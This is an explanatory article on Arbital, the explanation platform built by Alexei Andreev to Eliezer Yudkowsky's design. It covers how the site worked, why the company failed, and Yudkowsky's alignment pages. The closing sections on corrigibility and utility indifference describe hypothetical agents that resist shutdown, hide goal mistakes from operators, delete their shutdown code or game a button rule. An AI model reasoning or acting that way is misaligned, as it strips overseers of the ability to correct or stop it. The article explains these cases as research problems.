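# Arbital: the explanation platform of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alexei Andreev, and what became of it

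## What was Arbital meant to do, who built it, and how did it work?

Arbital was a startup and website that tried to explain difficult subjects better than Wikipedia does by giving each reader a sequence of pages suited to what they already knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed it, and Alexei Andreev began building it in January 2015. It failed as a company, but it came to host much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, or what is good, even when the systems are very capable.

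Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does alignment research. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, which imported Arbital's alignment pages in 2025.

### Founding and roles

Most public information about the company's early history comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), a chronological account he posted on LessWrong after Yudkowsky and the rest of the team had reviewed it. He warned that his dates were fuzzy.

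By this account, Yudkowsky approached Andreev around the summer of 2014 with an idea that Andreev vaguely understood as software for mapping knowledge. Andreev looked for earlier attempts and found many, mostly hobby projects and a few serious ones, all defunct as far as he could tell. He could not see what made this one different, so he said no. Yudkowsky seems to have been well aware of the precedents, since he first called the project Zanaduu, which Andreev explained as a play on "Xanadu-doomed". Xanadu, the hypertext system that Ted Nelson began in 1960, became a byword for unfinished software.

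In January 2015, tired of looking for a startup idea, Andreev came back to it. He still saw plenty of warning signs, but he trusted Yudkowsky's record and reckoned that at worst he would build a tool useful to one person. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code. Andreev expected to reach a minimum viable product, the simplest version that can test whether people want it, in a few months. The date kept slipping as he understood more of what Yudkowsky had in mind, and he didn't feel he was starting to grasp the whole idea until around the summer of 2015. Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on what Arbital was and why the world needed it. At the end of the year they opened a private test version to MIRI, after Andreev had spent about a month simplifying the screens with a designer, Greg Schwartz. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around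 April 2016.

In the postmortem, Andreev described himself as a single founder. When a commenter asked what Yudkowsky's official role had been, Andreev replied on LessWrong, "Advisor." Asked whether advisors commonly have such far-reaching control over what a founder does, he answered, "No." The title of advisor fits a little oddly with Arbital's public call for investors, which listed Yudkowsky's e-mail address beside Andreev's and invited readers to a discussion with "the Company's officers". But a listed address does not make him an officer, and Andreev's answer is the most direct evidence available. Andreev estimated that, in practice, the team followed Yudkowsky's direct vision for a year and a half. Then the other three, who were often stuck waiting for Yudkowsky's guidance, took charge of the design and asked for his input only on specific points.

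### The aims

About a year into the work, Yudkowsky explained Arbital's purpose on one of its pages, *Arbital: Solving online explanations*. He wrote that he had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was 15, first in long essays and then in sequences of linked blog posts, and that neither had worked well enough.

Yudkowsky thought Wikipedia was good for looking up facts, such as the population of Melbourne, but worse at explaining ideas. Someone who wants to understand Bayes' rule, the law of probability that determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, finds a page of equations that suits some readers and is too hard for others. He did not blame Wikipedia's editors for this. A good explanation for a programmer is too hard for a high school student who is good at mathematics, and one written for the student would bore a mathematician. Writing many versions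 of each page would make Wikipedia hard to navigate, because people find pages by searching for the obvious name, which works only while there are few pages per subject. So accessible explanations end up scattered around the internet, where readers have no good way to find the one that suits them or to learn what they should read first. The only systematic solution he could point to was a series of college courses, with textbooks that assume knowledge of all the previous ones.

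He therefore saw the problem as one of structure and interface as much as of writing. He imagined a reader who meets an unfamiliar term and opens a pop-up summary of it. If still lost, the reader turns to the least technical version of the page, and if that doesn't help either, presses a button that plots a learning path to the concept.

Yudkowsky's larger hope was to do for arguments what Wikipedia had done for facts such as the population of Melbourne, which people stopped disputing at length once it was recorded in one place. He wanted a system in which "an argument only needs to happen once", with its branches recorded alongside some indication of who believes what. He conceded that this was a considerably harder problem and that the existing software addressed none of its new parts. He still saw explanation as a first step, because a single link that serves every reader, whatever mathematics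 they know, removes some of the repetition from online debate. If the larger project failed, he thought that making knowledge easier to learn would be worthwhile by itself.

Andreev came to understand the whole as five problems, which the team would take roughly in order but partly in parallel:

1. **Explanations.** Each page explains one concept, where a Wikipedia page lists facts, and the site arranges pages into a sequence for the individual reader.
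2. **Debate.** People blog and comment on Arbital, and the discussion of a subject stays in one place and at a high standard.
3. **Notifications.** Readers hear about new replies and articles, and writers hear about comments and proposed edits.
4. **Rating.** The site works out which pages and comments are good, and resists people who try to game the result. Andreev thought that a good enough solution could replace Yelp, the site for reviews of businesses.
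5. **Karma.** The site rates its users and decides what each may do, including how far standing in one field, such as mathematics, should count in another, such as art.

The founders most wanted to explain AI safety. But they thought a site only about that, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely used or accepted, so from 2016 they concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Very little of the plan beyond the first stage was built. Andreev estimated that they built perhaps 15% of what Yudkowsky's document described. Some of the gaps affected the site from the start. When Yudkowsky wrote his page, only selected people could edit or comment because the karma rules did not exist yet.

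### The money

Yudkowsky also used that page to seek funding. He wrote that one programmer could not finish Arbital and that it needed early-stage investment. He could not raise the money from the general public, because the part of the American JOBS Act of 2012 that allows crowdfunding of shares (Title III) had not yet taken effect. Title II already let companies advertise for investment if they accepted it only from accredited investors, people whose income or wealth is above certain thresholds. The page relied on Title II and included a notice that it was not itself an offer of securities.

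In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors in what Andreev called a pre-seed round. A few knew Andreev personally, but most invested because of Yudkowsky. Andreev did not name the investors, and no public list seems to exist. When a commenter complained that the postmortem contained nothing about a business plan, Andreev answered that the founders had planned to make a lot of money, but that the steps from what they were building to any income were too indirect.

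### Requisites, lenses and summaries

Arbital's central device was the requisite, which its page on requisites defines as the site's unit of knowledge. Any page could serve as a requisite, and the site then stored each reader's state for it: not known (the default), known, or wanted. Readers could mark a concept as understood at the foot of its page, and they acquired requisites automatically as they went through the pages that taught them. The wanted state usually came from a questionnaire. Authors recorded which requisites each page taught and which it required.

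A lens was an alternative version of a page on the same subject, shown to the reader as a tab. In *Arbital features*, Andreev (2015) gave the example of derivatives, where the primary page would use limits and full notation, while a lens could start from the idea of a tangent and use a lot of pictures. Authors could also make lenses for exercises, for a terse formal definition, or for links to good explanations elsewhere. Lenses were meant to serve different audiences, so authors were not supposed to make one because they disagreed with a page. Somebody who thought a page was beyond repair could write a new lens, and if readers liked it better, it could become the primary one. The guidance on the primary lens was not wholly consistent, because Arbital's page on lenses told authors to aim it at the most likely audience, whereas the site's guide *How to author on Arbital!* assumed that the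 main page is always the most technical.

Pop-up summaries helped with smaller gaps in a reader's knowledge. When a reader hovered over a link to another Arbital page, which the team called a greenlink, a short summary of that page appeared, along with the summaries of any lenses it had. The authoring guide advised authors not to make an idea a requisite if a reader could pick it up from its summary. Requisites covered only the minimum a reader had to learn first, so an author did not need one for every concept in a proof.

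The text within a page could also vary by reader. Yudkowsky's *Bayes' rule: Log-odds form* (2016) contains a remark that infinity does not behave like an ordinary number. Readers whose record included "Math 2", the third of four levels of mathematical ability, saw the symbol $\aleph_0$ there, and everyone else saw the word "infinity".

### Plotting a path

A path was a reading order that the site generated for one reader from these records. Arbital's description of the algorithm has five steps:

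1. Collect the requisites that the reader wants to learn.
2. Remove those that the reader already knows.
3. For each one left, find a page that teaches it and add that page to the path.
4. Take the requirements of the pages just added, and go back to step 2 with them.
5. When nothing is left to add, put the pages in a line, so that every requisite comes before the pages that need it.

When several pages taught the same requisite, a scoring function chose one, preferring pages with fewer requirements, other things being equal. If two pages required each other, directly or through a chain of other pages, no correct order existed, so the software broke the circle at an arbitrary point. Authors who disliked the resulting order could add requirements or set the sequence by hand.

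The following example of these steps uses simplified requirements, not the ones Arbital stored. A reader knows arithmetic, basic probability and conditional probability (the probability of one thing given another), and wants to learn the log-odds form of Bayes' rule. The page on that form requires the odds form and logarithms. The odds-form page requires odds and conditional probability, and the page on odds requires basic probability. The logarithm page requires only arithmetic.

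| Round | Requisites to check | Dropped as known | Pages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log-odds form | None | Log-odds form |
| 2 | Odds form, logarithms | None | Odds form, Logarithms |
| 3 | Odds, conditional probability, arithmetic | Conditional probability, arithmetic | Odds |
| 4 | Basic probability | Basic probability | None |

The saving comes from the third column. When the algorithm drops conditional probability, it also drops whatever a page on conditional probability would have required. Four pages remain. Odds must come before the odds form, and the log-odds page must come last, but logarithms can go anywhere before it, so there are three acceptable orders. The algorithm is guaranteed to produce one of them, but it doesn't consider which is the most pleasant to read.

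On the last page the reader meets this equation, where $H_i$ and $H_j$ are two rival hypotheses and $e$ is the evidence:

$$\log \frac{P(H_i \mid e)}{P(H_j \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(H_i)}{P(H_j)} + \log \frac{P(e \mid H_i)}{P(e \mid H_j)}$$

Belief after the evidence equals belief before it plus the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky's example is a traveller at an airport who expects to be picked up by either Andrew or Betty, with even odds. The car is blue, which is twice as likely if Andrew is driving; it honks, which is four times as likely with Betty; and it is already there, which is twice as likely with Betty. The odds for Betty against Andrew are therefore $(1:2) \times (4:1) \times (2:1) = (4:1)$. In base-2 logarithms, this becomes $-1 + 2 + 1 = +2$, which is again 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of Betty. The path has two branches because someone who had met neither odds nor logarithms could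 not follow this.

Real records were less tidy. The stored data for a neighbouring page, Yudkowsky's *Bayes' rule: Proportional form* (2016), list five requirements: odds, conditional probability, the odds form, Math 2 and Bayes' rule itself. They also list Bayes' rule as one of the page's subjects, which shows how requirements could become circular. The page's history shows that people adjusted these settings by hand. In July 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI replaced a requirement about probability notation with odds and conditional probability, and in August Andreev raised the mathematical level from Math 1 to Math 2. The tailoring therefore depended on many small judgements that somebody had to make and keep revising. Andreev later thought the team had spent far too long on it, trying to get about 30 pages to work in just the right way. He thought a larger stock of pages would have settled many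 of their debates, but Arbital had too few writers to produce one.

### The Bayes' Rule Guide

Yudkowsky wrote Arbital's *Bayes' rule: Guide* to show the platform off. It opens with a question about which of four cases fits the reader best. Readers who want a basic understanding get three pages, which use diagrams to lead up to the odds form. Those who also want to know why people make so much of the rule get eight, and the added pages include ones on extraordinary claims and scientific virtues. Those who want everything get twelve, adding the proportional, log-odds, vector and probability forms. Readers who are comfortable with algebra and in a hurry get a single condensed page. Buttons labelled "Say what?" and "Go faster" let people switch between versions as they read.

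The four answers set only two requisites, "Bayes' Rule and its different forms" and "Bayes' Rule and its implications", each to wanted or not wanted. The guide's text also lists the pages for each of the longer routes. The guide therefore shows what a tailored explanation is like to read, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the algorithm could find good routes through a large body of pages by many authors. Even in this guide, the path was marking the wrong requisite, according to a note on the closing page.

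Yudkowsky's older essay on the same subject, *Bayes’ Theorem*, gained a notice at the top that sent readers to the "vastly improved" guide. Freethought Blogs' *Back to Basics* (2018) describes going to the old essay for a friend who wanted an explainer, following the notice, and finding a guide that adapted to the prior experience readers reported. The post also praises the diagrams and the use of several explanations for one concept.

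In *Examples first*, the blogger drossbucket calls the guide's questionnaire clunky and prescriptive, and compares it to a Choose Your Own Adventure book in which every adventure is Bayes' theorem again. People can generally tell whether they follow an explanation once they see it, drossbucket argues, so it is more useful to put many explanations in one place and let readers look. drossbucket also objects, more fundamentally, that Arbital sorted explanations by level rather than by style. The mathematician William Thurston had listed many ways of thinking about a derivative, and several of them are no more advanced than the others but appeal to different people. drossbucket regularly read university mathematics, yet liked the beginners' version of the guide best because it worked through concrete examples.

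The software could have met much of this complaint. The documentation encouraged lenses that differed in style, such as those with pictures, examples or exercises. But the guide itself was divided mostly by mathematical level, as the authoring guide acknowledged, and its authors had worked to keep the pattern that simple. The complaint therefore applies more to the guide than to Arbital's design. Yudkowsky also cautioned that the guide was "just a demo" and that Arbital did not yet have all the features that explaining things required.

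It is unclear whether the design helped readers. The team revised the guide over several months and improved its retention figures, and Andreev reported that lots of people read it and loved it, but he could not tell whether they loved the format or Yudkowsky's prose. The site had between 50 and 200 readers a day at the time, most of them redirected from the old essay, so a good part of the audience had come looking for Yudkowsky's writing. Readers would also not notice good tailoring, since they never saw the pages that the algorithm left out. The team could have tested the design by giving some readers the same prose without the tailoring and comparing the results, but Andreev mentions no such trial in his account.

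## Why did Arbital fail?

Arbital failed because very few people besides Yudkowsky wrote for it. The people involved don't dispute this, but they disagree about whether the team looked for writers too late, whether writing explanations together was inherently unappealing work, and whether Yudkowsky's full design would have attracted writers if the team had built it.

### From the private beta to the closure

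The first warning came in April 2015, about three months into the work, when Andreev showed some people what he had. They said it sounded interesting but perhaps wasn't for them. He discounted this because there was little to look at and he could not yet convey the whole idea. He then hoped that the private test version for MIRI would bring in users other than Yudkowsky. By his account in the *Arbital postmortem*, it took many months for others at MIRI to start using it, and they did so slowly. Meanwhile, he had built features he could not test, such as a question-and-answer system that nobody was using to ask questions.

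After Rogstad and Zolayvar joined in April 2016, the team turned to mathematics. They invited people to write, held a writing party and opened a chat channel. Eric Bruylant, who worked part-time on the community, gathered a small group there. At its height, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. Soares contributed a guide to logarithms. The team hoped that publishing guides like this regularly would build an audience, but few people could write at that level, and fewer had the time to do it unpaid. The team spent much of its programming time in these months on requisites.

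By August 2016, the month of the funding round, the team could see that things were going badly. They stopped taking product direction from Yudkowsky. Then, after about a month of deliberation, they gave up on mathematics and went straight to debate, the second of the five problems.

The new design centred on claims, which were pages that each stated a proposition and let readers record a probability or a degree of agreement. People would blog on Arbital, turn the points they were arguing about into claims and reuse one another's claims, so that anyone could see where people agreed and disagreed. The team had ruled out a branching tree of arguments and rebuttals almost from the start, because such trees are hard to read and laborious to maintain. Andreev thought claims worked moderately well. One of his favourite pages from the period collected predictions from the blog Slate Star Codex.

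In late November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, which called for the community around LessWrong to have one place for its conversations again after the forum's decline. Within a few weeks Andreev and Eric Bruylant (2016) offered Arbital as that place in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. They wrote that they had money for at least a year and that Salamon was advising them. They expected Arbital's final features to be something like those of Reddit, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and the core of Facebook combined. Their best guess was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement. At the time, they were running a closed beta and admitting people to the main discussion area a few at a time.

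At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. When he came back he no longer believed in the plan, while Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to stay with it. They discussed running two projects in parallel, with Salamon helping to mediate, but Rogstad and Zolayvar left and Andreev kept Arbital. In *What’s up with Arbital?*, which he posted on LessWrong around that spring, he wrote that explanations and debate had both failed, that the old site would stay up, and that he was starting Arbital 2.0.

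Andreev planned Arbital 2.0 as a blogging network, a "Tumblr for mathematicians". He chose mathematicians because he thought no good blogging software gave them proper support for LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas. He e-mailed more than 100 mathematical bloggers he didn't know and got a good number of enthusiastic replies. Each user would have several channels on different subjects, so that readers could follow someone's posts on AI without also getting their posts on scuba diving. Once the network had enough users, he meant to steer it back towards explanations and debate. He got about 70% of the software written. Around the summer he became unable to work on it, though he still believed in the idea, and after struggling for the rest of the year he gave up. He announced in the *Arbital postmortem*, dated 30 January 2018, that he was shutting the company down, and did not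 give lack of money as a reason.

### Many readers, few writers

People were enthusiastic when the team described a site full of intuitive mathematical explanations, but Andreev eventually noticed that they all wanted to read the explanations and almost none of them would write any. People who said they would love a debate platform also expected somebody else to do most of the work, and he admitted that he did too. He had considered paying authors, but a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, and he did not think paying them would scale.

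Writers also wanted readers, but readers wanted good content, which someone had to write first. Andreev's main regret was not solving this problem by recruiting whichever users he could get soonest, even if they didn't fit the plan. At the end of 2015, for example, he could have pushed to move the Agent Foundations forum, where researchers discussed MIRI's kind of technical work, onto Arbital. Later he could have courted bloggers who would bring their audiences. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or enjoyed it.

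The most useful account of why people did not write for Arbital comes from Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician whom the team approached in 2016. Yuan agreed to consider it but then made only a handful of small edits. Yuan compared Arbital with Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where writing was if anything "too easy and addictive". Someone who answers a question there already has a topic and a reader, and is thanked quickly, while an Arbital page seemed to offer none of these.

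Yuan also objected to the whole idea of a long modular sequence written by several people, and wasn't willing to write part or all of one casually. Anyone who wrote just a few pages would depend on other pages they hadn't checked, and would have to fit into a framing they might not like. Writing the whole sequence alone meant keeping track of everything the reader had seen so far while guessing where an unknown audience would get lost.

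This reluctance was a deeper problem than missing rewards, because the path algorithm could tailor a route only if many authors wrote explanations that relied on one another. Andreev wished he had recruited more energetically, but that would have met the same reluctance. Yuan is only one person, recalling a decision from about two years earlier. But Andreev had found independently that modular explanations were very hard to write, and doubly so when they had to form a coherent sequence. After reading Yuan's comment, he said it was even clearer to him how hard it is to make collaborative explanation work.

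Wikipedia is the obvious counterexample, since its authors get little public credit either. A commenter called Jan, who was the seventh registered user of Czech Wikipedia and helped to found its community, answered that the encyclopedia was written by a dedicated group rather than passing visitors. That group had its own hierarchy, social rewards and a chance of gaining real power. Much of Jan's early work there was translating norms and setting up procedures for feedback and disputes, and Jan saw almost none of this "community design" in Andreev's account. Andreev broadly agreed, but replied that Bruylant, who knew the Wikipedia community, had done some of it. Jan had also expected every other rival to Wikipedia to fail, but that prediction was likely to come true whatever the cause, so it doesn't favor this explanation. Arbital could in principle have copied Wikipedia's rewards, but it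 would have been harder to make its pages stand on their own, as Wikipedia articles do.

Other critics thought Arbital had turned volunteers away. In the comments on *What's up with Arbital?*, people described a waiting list and a failed attempt to register. By default, users could only propose a comment, which the page's owner then had to approve, because the team had worried about trolls (prematurely, Andreev conceded). The main list of mathematics pages could take 30 seconds to load. Someone who had been involved in Citizendium, a failed competitor to Wikipedia, thought openness was the key difference between the projects that worked and those that didn't.

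Andreev denied that the site was still invite-only. He said that the team had approached many people and several forums about mathematics, and that the people they approached about debate were already keen bloggers, so less enthusiastic people would have contributed even less. He conceded that they had probably made a mistake about openness, but couldn't say when. He thought the bigger problem was that they never decided what users should do once they arrived. His manner with volunteers probably didn't help. When a reader offered to start writing about set theory and analysis if someone persuaded them, Andreev answered, "I'm not into persuading people," and told the reader to go for it. The reader later asked where to send contributions.

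The restrictions probably mattered most in the debate phase, when the team deliberately let people in slowly. They explain less about the mathematics, because the team sought out authors for it but got few.

Liron Shapira's *The Power to Judge Startup Ideas* (2019) gives a more general test, in which founders describe one specific person with a problem, what that person does about it now, why that isn't enough, and how the product would make things better. In a comment under the post, Shapira, who founded a relationship-coaching company, repeated an earlier verdict on Arbital that a new product needs one sharp spike of value to break into a crowded market, and that "a breadboard full of little bumps of value" isn't enough. Value here means how much better the product is for a particular user than that user's next-best alternative.

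A reader of the Bayes' rule guide could pass this test. One commenter on the postmortem wrote that they had given up on understanding the rule until the guide taught them and their daughter to reason with it. But Yuan, a potential author, preferred the next-best alternative, Math Stack Exchange. Another commenter objected to Shapira's test, arguing that companies often win by doing many small things better than their rivals. That seems right for food delivery, where customers already know what they want, but Arbital was asking its authors to take up a new kind of work.

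### The dispute over the minimum viable product

Throughout 2015 Andreev wanted to build something small, release it and learn from its users. Yudkowsky thought that users don't know what they want and can't give meaningful feedback until they have used the product, so the first version had to be the best tool for some particular workflow. Yudkowsky also told Andreev that he could tell whether they were building it correctly, and that he could bring in users as soon as it was ready. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) contains a dialogue about this disagreement, and Andreev identified himself as its "Startup Founder 1".

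The postmortem appeared a few months after the book, which several commenters thought it refuted. One pointed out that every version of Arbital relied on many people creating content, that user behaviour kept suggesting they wouldn't, and that the company had spent heavily on evidence it could have had almost for free. Edan Maor, a software entrepreneur who comments as edanm, thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of a minimum viable product. Maor argued that it is meant to find the assumptions behind a plan and test them quickly, so it need not be a product at all.

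Maor suggested ways Arbital could have tested its ideas before building the full platform. The founders could have asked people to write explanations before any software existed. They could have put Yudkowsky's pages on a plain website with no editing tools to test the reading experience, which Maor estimated would take about a week of coding by hand. They could also have published one guide and asked people to sign up for a newsletter to test reader demand. Maor added that Arbital's failure doesn't prove this advice right, since most startups fail anyway.

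Yudkowsky's side of the argument has some merit. Another commenter observed that a release is a useful test only if its failure would give the founders reason to stop. Arbital's early versions were poor tests by that standard, because Yudkowsky did not expect them to attract many users and had said so. Andreev thought in hindsight that he should have drawn detailed pictures of the screens, printed them and shown them to people, which would have taken a month or two. He never got round to it, partly because the real product always seemed to be a month or two away.

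I would not expect drawings to have settled much, though.

The team used mock-ups and interviews in the debate phase and got what Andreev called mild support from bloggers, but learned little from it. Before that, people had praised the mathematics site but had not written for it. Yuan remembered responding in 2016 to mild social pressure to be enthusiastic. Maor's first test avoids this problem because it involves asking people for pages, rather than for their opinions as in a survey or demonstration. With it, the team would probably have learned in a few weeks what they learned over the summer of 2016.

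### How an adviser's veto slowed the work

Andreev thought the main problem in August 2016 was the team's complete reliance on Yudkowsky to decide which features to build and how. When the programmers tried to do things their own way, Yudkowsky frequently overruled them. Andreev thought he always had a decent reason, and that both sides often had a point. But the programmers couldn't predict what Yudkowsky would want next, so they had to wait for him, and he wasn't in the office every day. He was also the only person using the product seriously, so feedback on many features came slowly.

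Some of the work went into details that solved a problem only Yudkowsky had, and even he did not use a few of the resulting features. Andreev often joked that they would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. He had taken comfort from an essay in which the investor Paul Graham says a startup can begin by building for a single user. That works if the user relies heavily on the product and resembles future users, and Andreev concluded that Yudkowsky met neither condition. Hardly anyone else writes explanations as long and complex as his.

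Andreev concluded that whoever runs a project should never do anything that doesn't make sense to them, even on advice that might be right. A founder who follows a strategy without understanding it can't explain it or move quickly, and doesn't learn from its mistakes. He also agreed with a commenter who suspected that the team had not been assertive enough in applying what it knew about building software.

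The veto explains the slow pace much better than it explains the shortage of writers. Once the team took over, all three members shared responsibility for the product, and their arguments over small details slowed the pace again. They still didn't find many users. Andreev also guessed that better priorities would have sped up development in 2015 by only about 25%.

### The features that nobody built

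Yudkowsky answered his critics in the comments on the *Arbital postmortem*. To a commenter who thought Arbital lacked a good plan for incentives, he replied that his design had from the start included incentives for people to write. He said the project ran out of time before anyone implemented them. He also said he had never predicted that any of the versions they did build would attract lots of users.

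If Yudkowsky is right, the shortage of writers is little evidence against his design, because the team never tried the part that was supposed to fix it. Andreev accepted that there was a good case for this. Two commenters asked Yudkowsky what the incentives were, but nobody in the thread described them. They may have been part of rating and karma, which came last in the plan. Another commenter found it curious that the team had put off such important features for years.

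The size of the design is a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation even if the incentives were good. The 15% or so that Andreev thought they had built took roughly three and a half programmer-years. At that rate, the rest would have taken all three programmers another six or seven years, and they had money for one or two years. They could have built the incentives first, but only by abandoning the planned order, as Andreev wished they had done to get users.

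Other people could not easily have finished Arbital either. Oliver Habryka, who joined after Andreev went on his break, said that Yudkowsky's written notes were not enough to reconstruct what he had in mind. Even people who had had several long conversations with Yudkowsky quickly proposed things he considered very bad ideas. The team had looked for someone who thought like him and could work on Arbital full time, but had not found anyone. Andreev therefore advised anyone who wanted to try again to start their own project and borrow what they could use from Arbital.

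## What did Yudkowsky write about AI alignment on Arbital?

Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about AI alignment, according to LessWrong's 2025 announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The founders had most wanted to explain AI safety, and Yudkowsky kept writing about it after the team turned to mathematics. One of the pages describes the state of research in early 2017.

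Arbital's index, which gives one name per page, credits Yudkowsky with most of the alignment pages and Nate Soares with the main page on corrigibility. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, posted his blog on AI control to Arbital and argued with Yudkowsky in the comments.

Most of these pages describe an AI as an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected score. The pages are largely about what goes wrong when such an agent is far more capable than the people who wrote the function.

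### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* splits it into two forms, using the example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The weak form is that such an agent could exist, because making paperclips is a tractable problem. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, and that wanting paperclips brings no difficulty beyond working out how to make them.

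Yudkowsky imagined aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble finding ways to make lots of paperclips, and they would still remember to harvest food. He argued that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well. The orthogonality thesis excludes goals that no payment could help anyone achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

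The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. It doesn't predict what researchers will build, or imply that every design suits every goal. It also isn't a form of moral relativism. A paperclip maximizer doesn't disagree with people about what is right, because it never considers the question and only works out how many paperclips each action will lead to. The thesis does contradict the ethical position that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it. Yudkowsky wanted the thesis as a premise for two practical conclusions, that people can build a nice AI and that, if they get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice by itself.

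The essay *General purpose intelligence* concedes that the thesis it defends is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that agents that value resources or knowledge for their own sake would outcompete an agent that wants them only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who expects a paperclip maximizer to neglect physics because it lacks curiosity is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the maximizer does. If studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximizer will see that and study it.

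This reply uses a concept that Arbital called efficiency. An efficient agent, in the index's summary, "never makes a mistake you can predict". An agent is epistemically efficient if nobody can tell beforehand whether its estimates are too high or too low, even if they are often wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if an observer can't find a strategy that would predictably serve its goals better. Someone who thinks they have spotted a better move than a top chess program's should suspect that they have missed something. The concept is more exact than "smarter than us", but it limits the reply to agents that are efficient. A weaker agent with no built-in curiosity might well neglect research whose benefits it couldn't foresee, so competition among early AIs could still favour some goals over others.

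Yudkowsky also argued that a capable agent need not abandon a silly goal when it reflects on it. Gandhi, he wrote, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and he doesn't want murders. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky also pointed to mathematical descriptions of self-modifying agents, none of which restrict the choice of utility function. The latest of these agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about, so they are much better evidence about what is possible in principle than about machines anyone could build. Yudkowsky reported that Christiano gave significant probability to the idea that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that goals friendly to humans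 may not be among them.

The orthogonality thesis was older than Arbital. The reading list in Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Orthogonality thesis*, starts with a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2013 post by Yudkowsky. Arbital's page mainly added a more careful statement of the thesis and replies to objections.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

An agent that collects stamps will not want anyone to make it collect bottle caps instead, since that would lead to fewer stamps. It will resist shutdown for the same reason, even if it has no survival instinct. If it learns that its operators meant to give it a different goal, it has a reason to hide the mistake from them.

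Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it or shut it down without resistance. The term comes from an earlier workshop paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The definition in Arbital's *Corrigibility* is slightly weaker. The agent must not interfere with corrections, manipulate its operators or obscure its thinking, and it must preserve these properties in any agents it builds. The definition leaves out active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, because people might prefer a passive machine to one that tries to assist in its own shutdown.

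Programmers can't just add a shutdown function to the code, because an agent that can rewrite itself would delete it. They have to make the agent want to shut down when somebody presses the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempts to do this. Let $U_X$ be the utility function for normal running and $U_Y$ one that rewards a safe shutdown. If the agent just switches from $U_X$ to $U_Y$ when somebody presses the button, it has an incentive to control whether the button is pressed. Suppose it expects 100 points from running normally and 10 from shutting down. It will then stop people from reaching the button. If the numbers were reversed, it would press the button itself or provoke someone into doing so.

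Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed cancelling the difference with a compensating term, $\theta$:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_X & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_Y + \theta & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_X \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_Y \mid a]$$

Here each maximum is the best expected score the agent can get from any action $a$. In the example, $\theta$ is 90 and both cases are worth 100, so the agent has no reason to care about the button.

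Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found the flaw, which is the minus sign in front of $U_Y$. If the agent deletes its shutdown code, so that the best it can expect after a press falls from 10 to −500, $\theta$ rises to 600 and a press is still worth 100 to the agent. The agent loses nothing by destroying its ability to shut down, and will do so for the slightest gain in normal operation. If it doesn't allow for these future changes in $\theta$, it will disapprove of the value that its later self uses, which makes it inconsistent over time.

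Another proposal was to have the agent act as though the chance of the button being pressed were fixed at, say, 25%, so that it wouldn't try to change that chance. But such an agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. Since it treats a press as 25% likely whatever happens, it would then act as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

Utility indifference was still an open problem when work on the page stopped. One commenter doubted that it was the right problem. The commenter argued that people had wanted corrigibility to follow from a kind of intellectual humility, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking that humility.

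Researchers are still studying why corrigibility is hard and how to achieve it. Thornley (2025) starts from two theorems, one from the 2015 corrigibility paper. They show that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, an agent will nearly always have a preference about when people shut it down. Armstrong's compensating term helps explain why. It makes two futures exactly equal in value, so a small improvement to either would make an ordinary agent prefer that one. Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths, even after such an improvement. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, finds no goal in the existing literature that is both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It introduces a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses the reward the agent predicts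 it would get if it could prevent updates with no downside.

### Why uncertainty does not secure deference

Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an AI unsure of what people want might let them correct it because they know more about that than it does. His objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's response to Stuart Russell's alignment group at Berkeley, which favors an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences it doesn't fully know.

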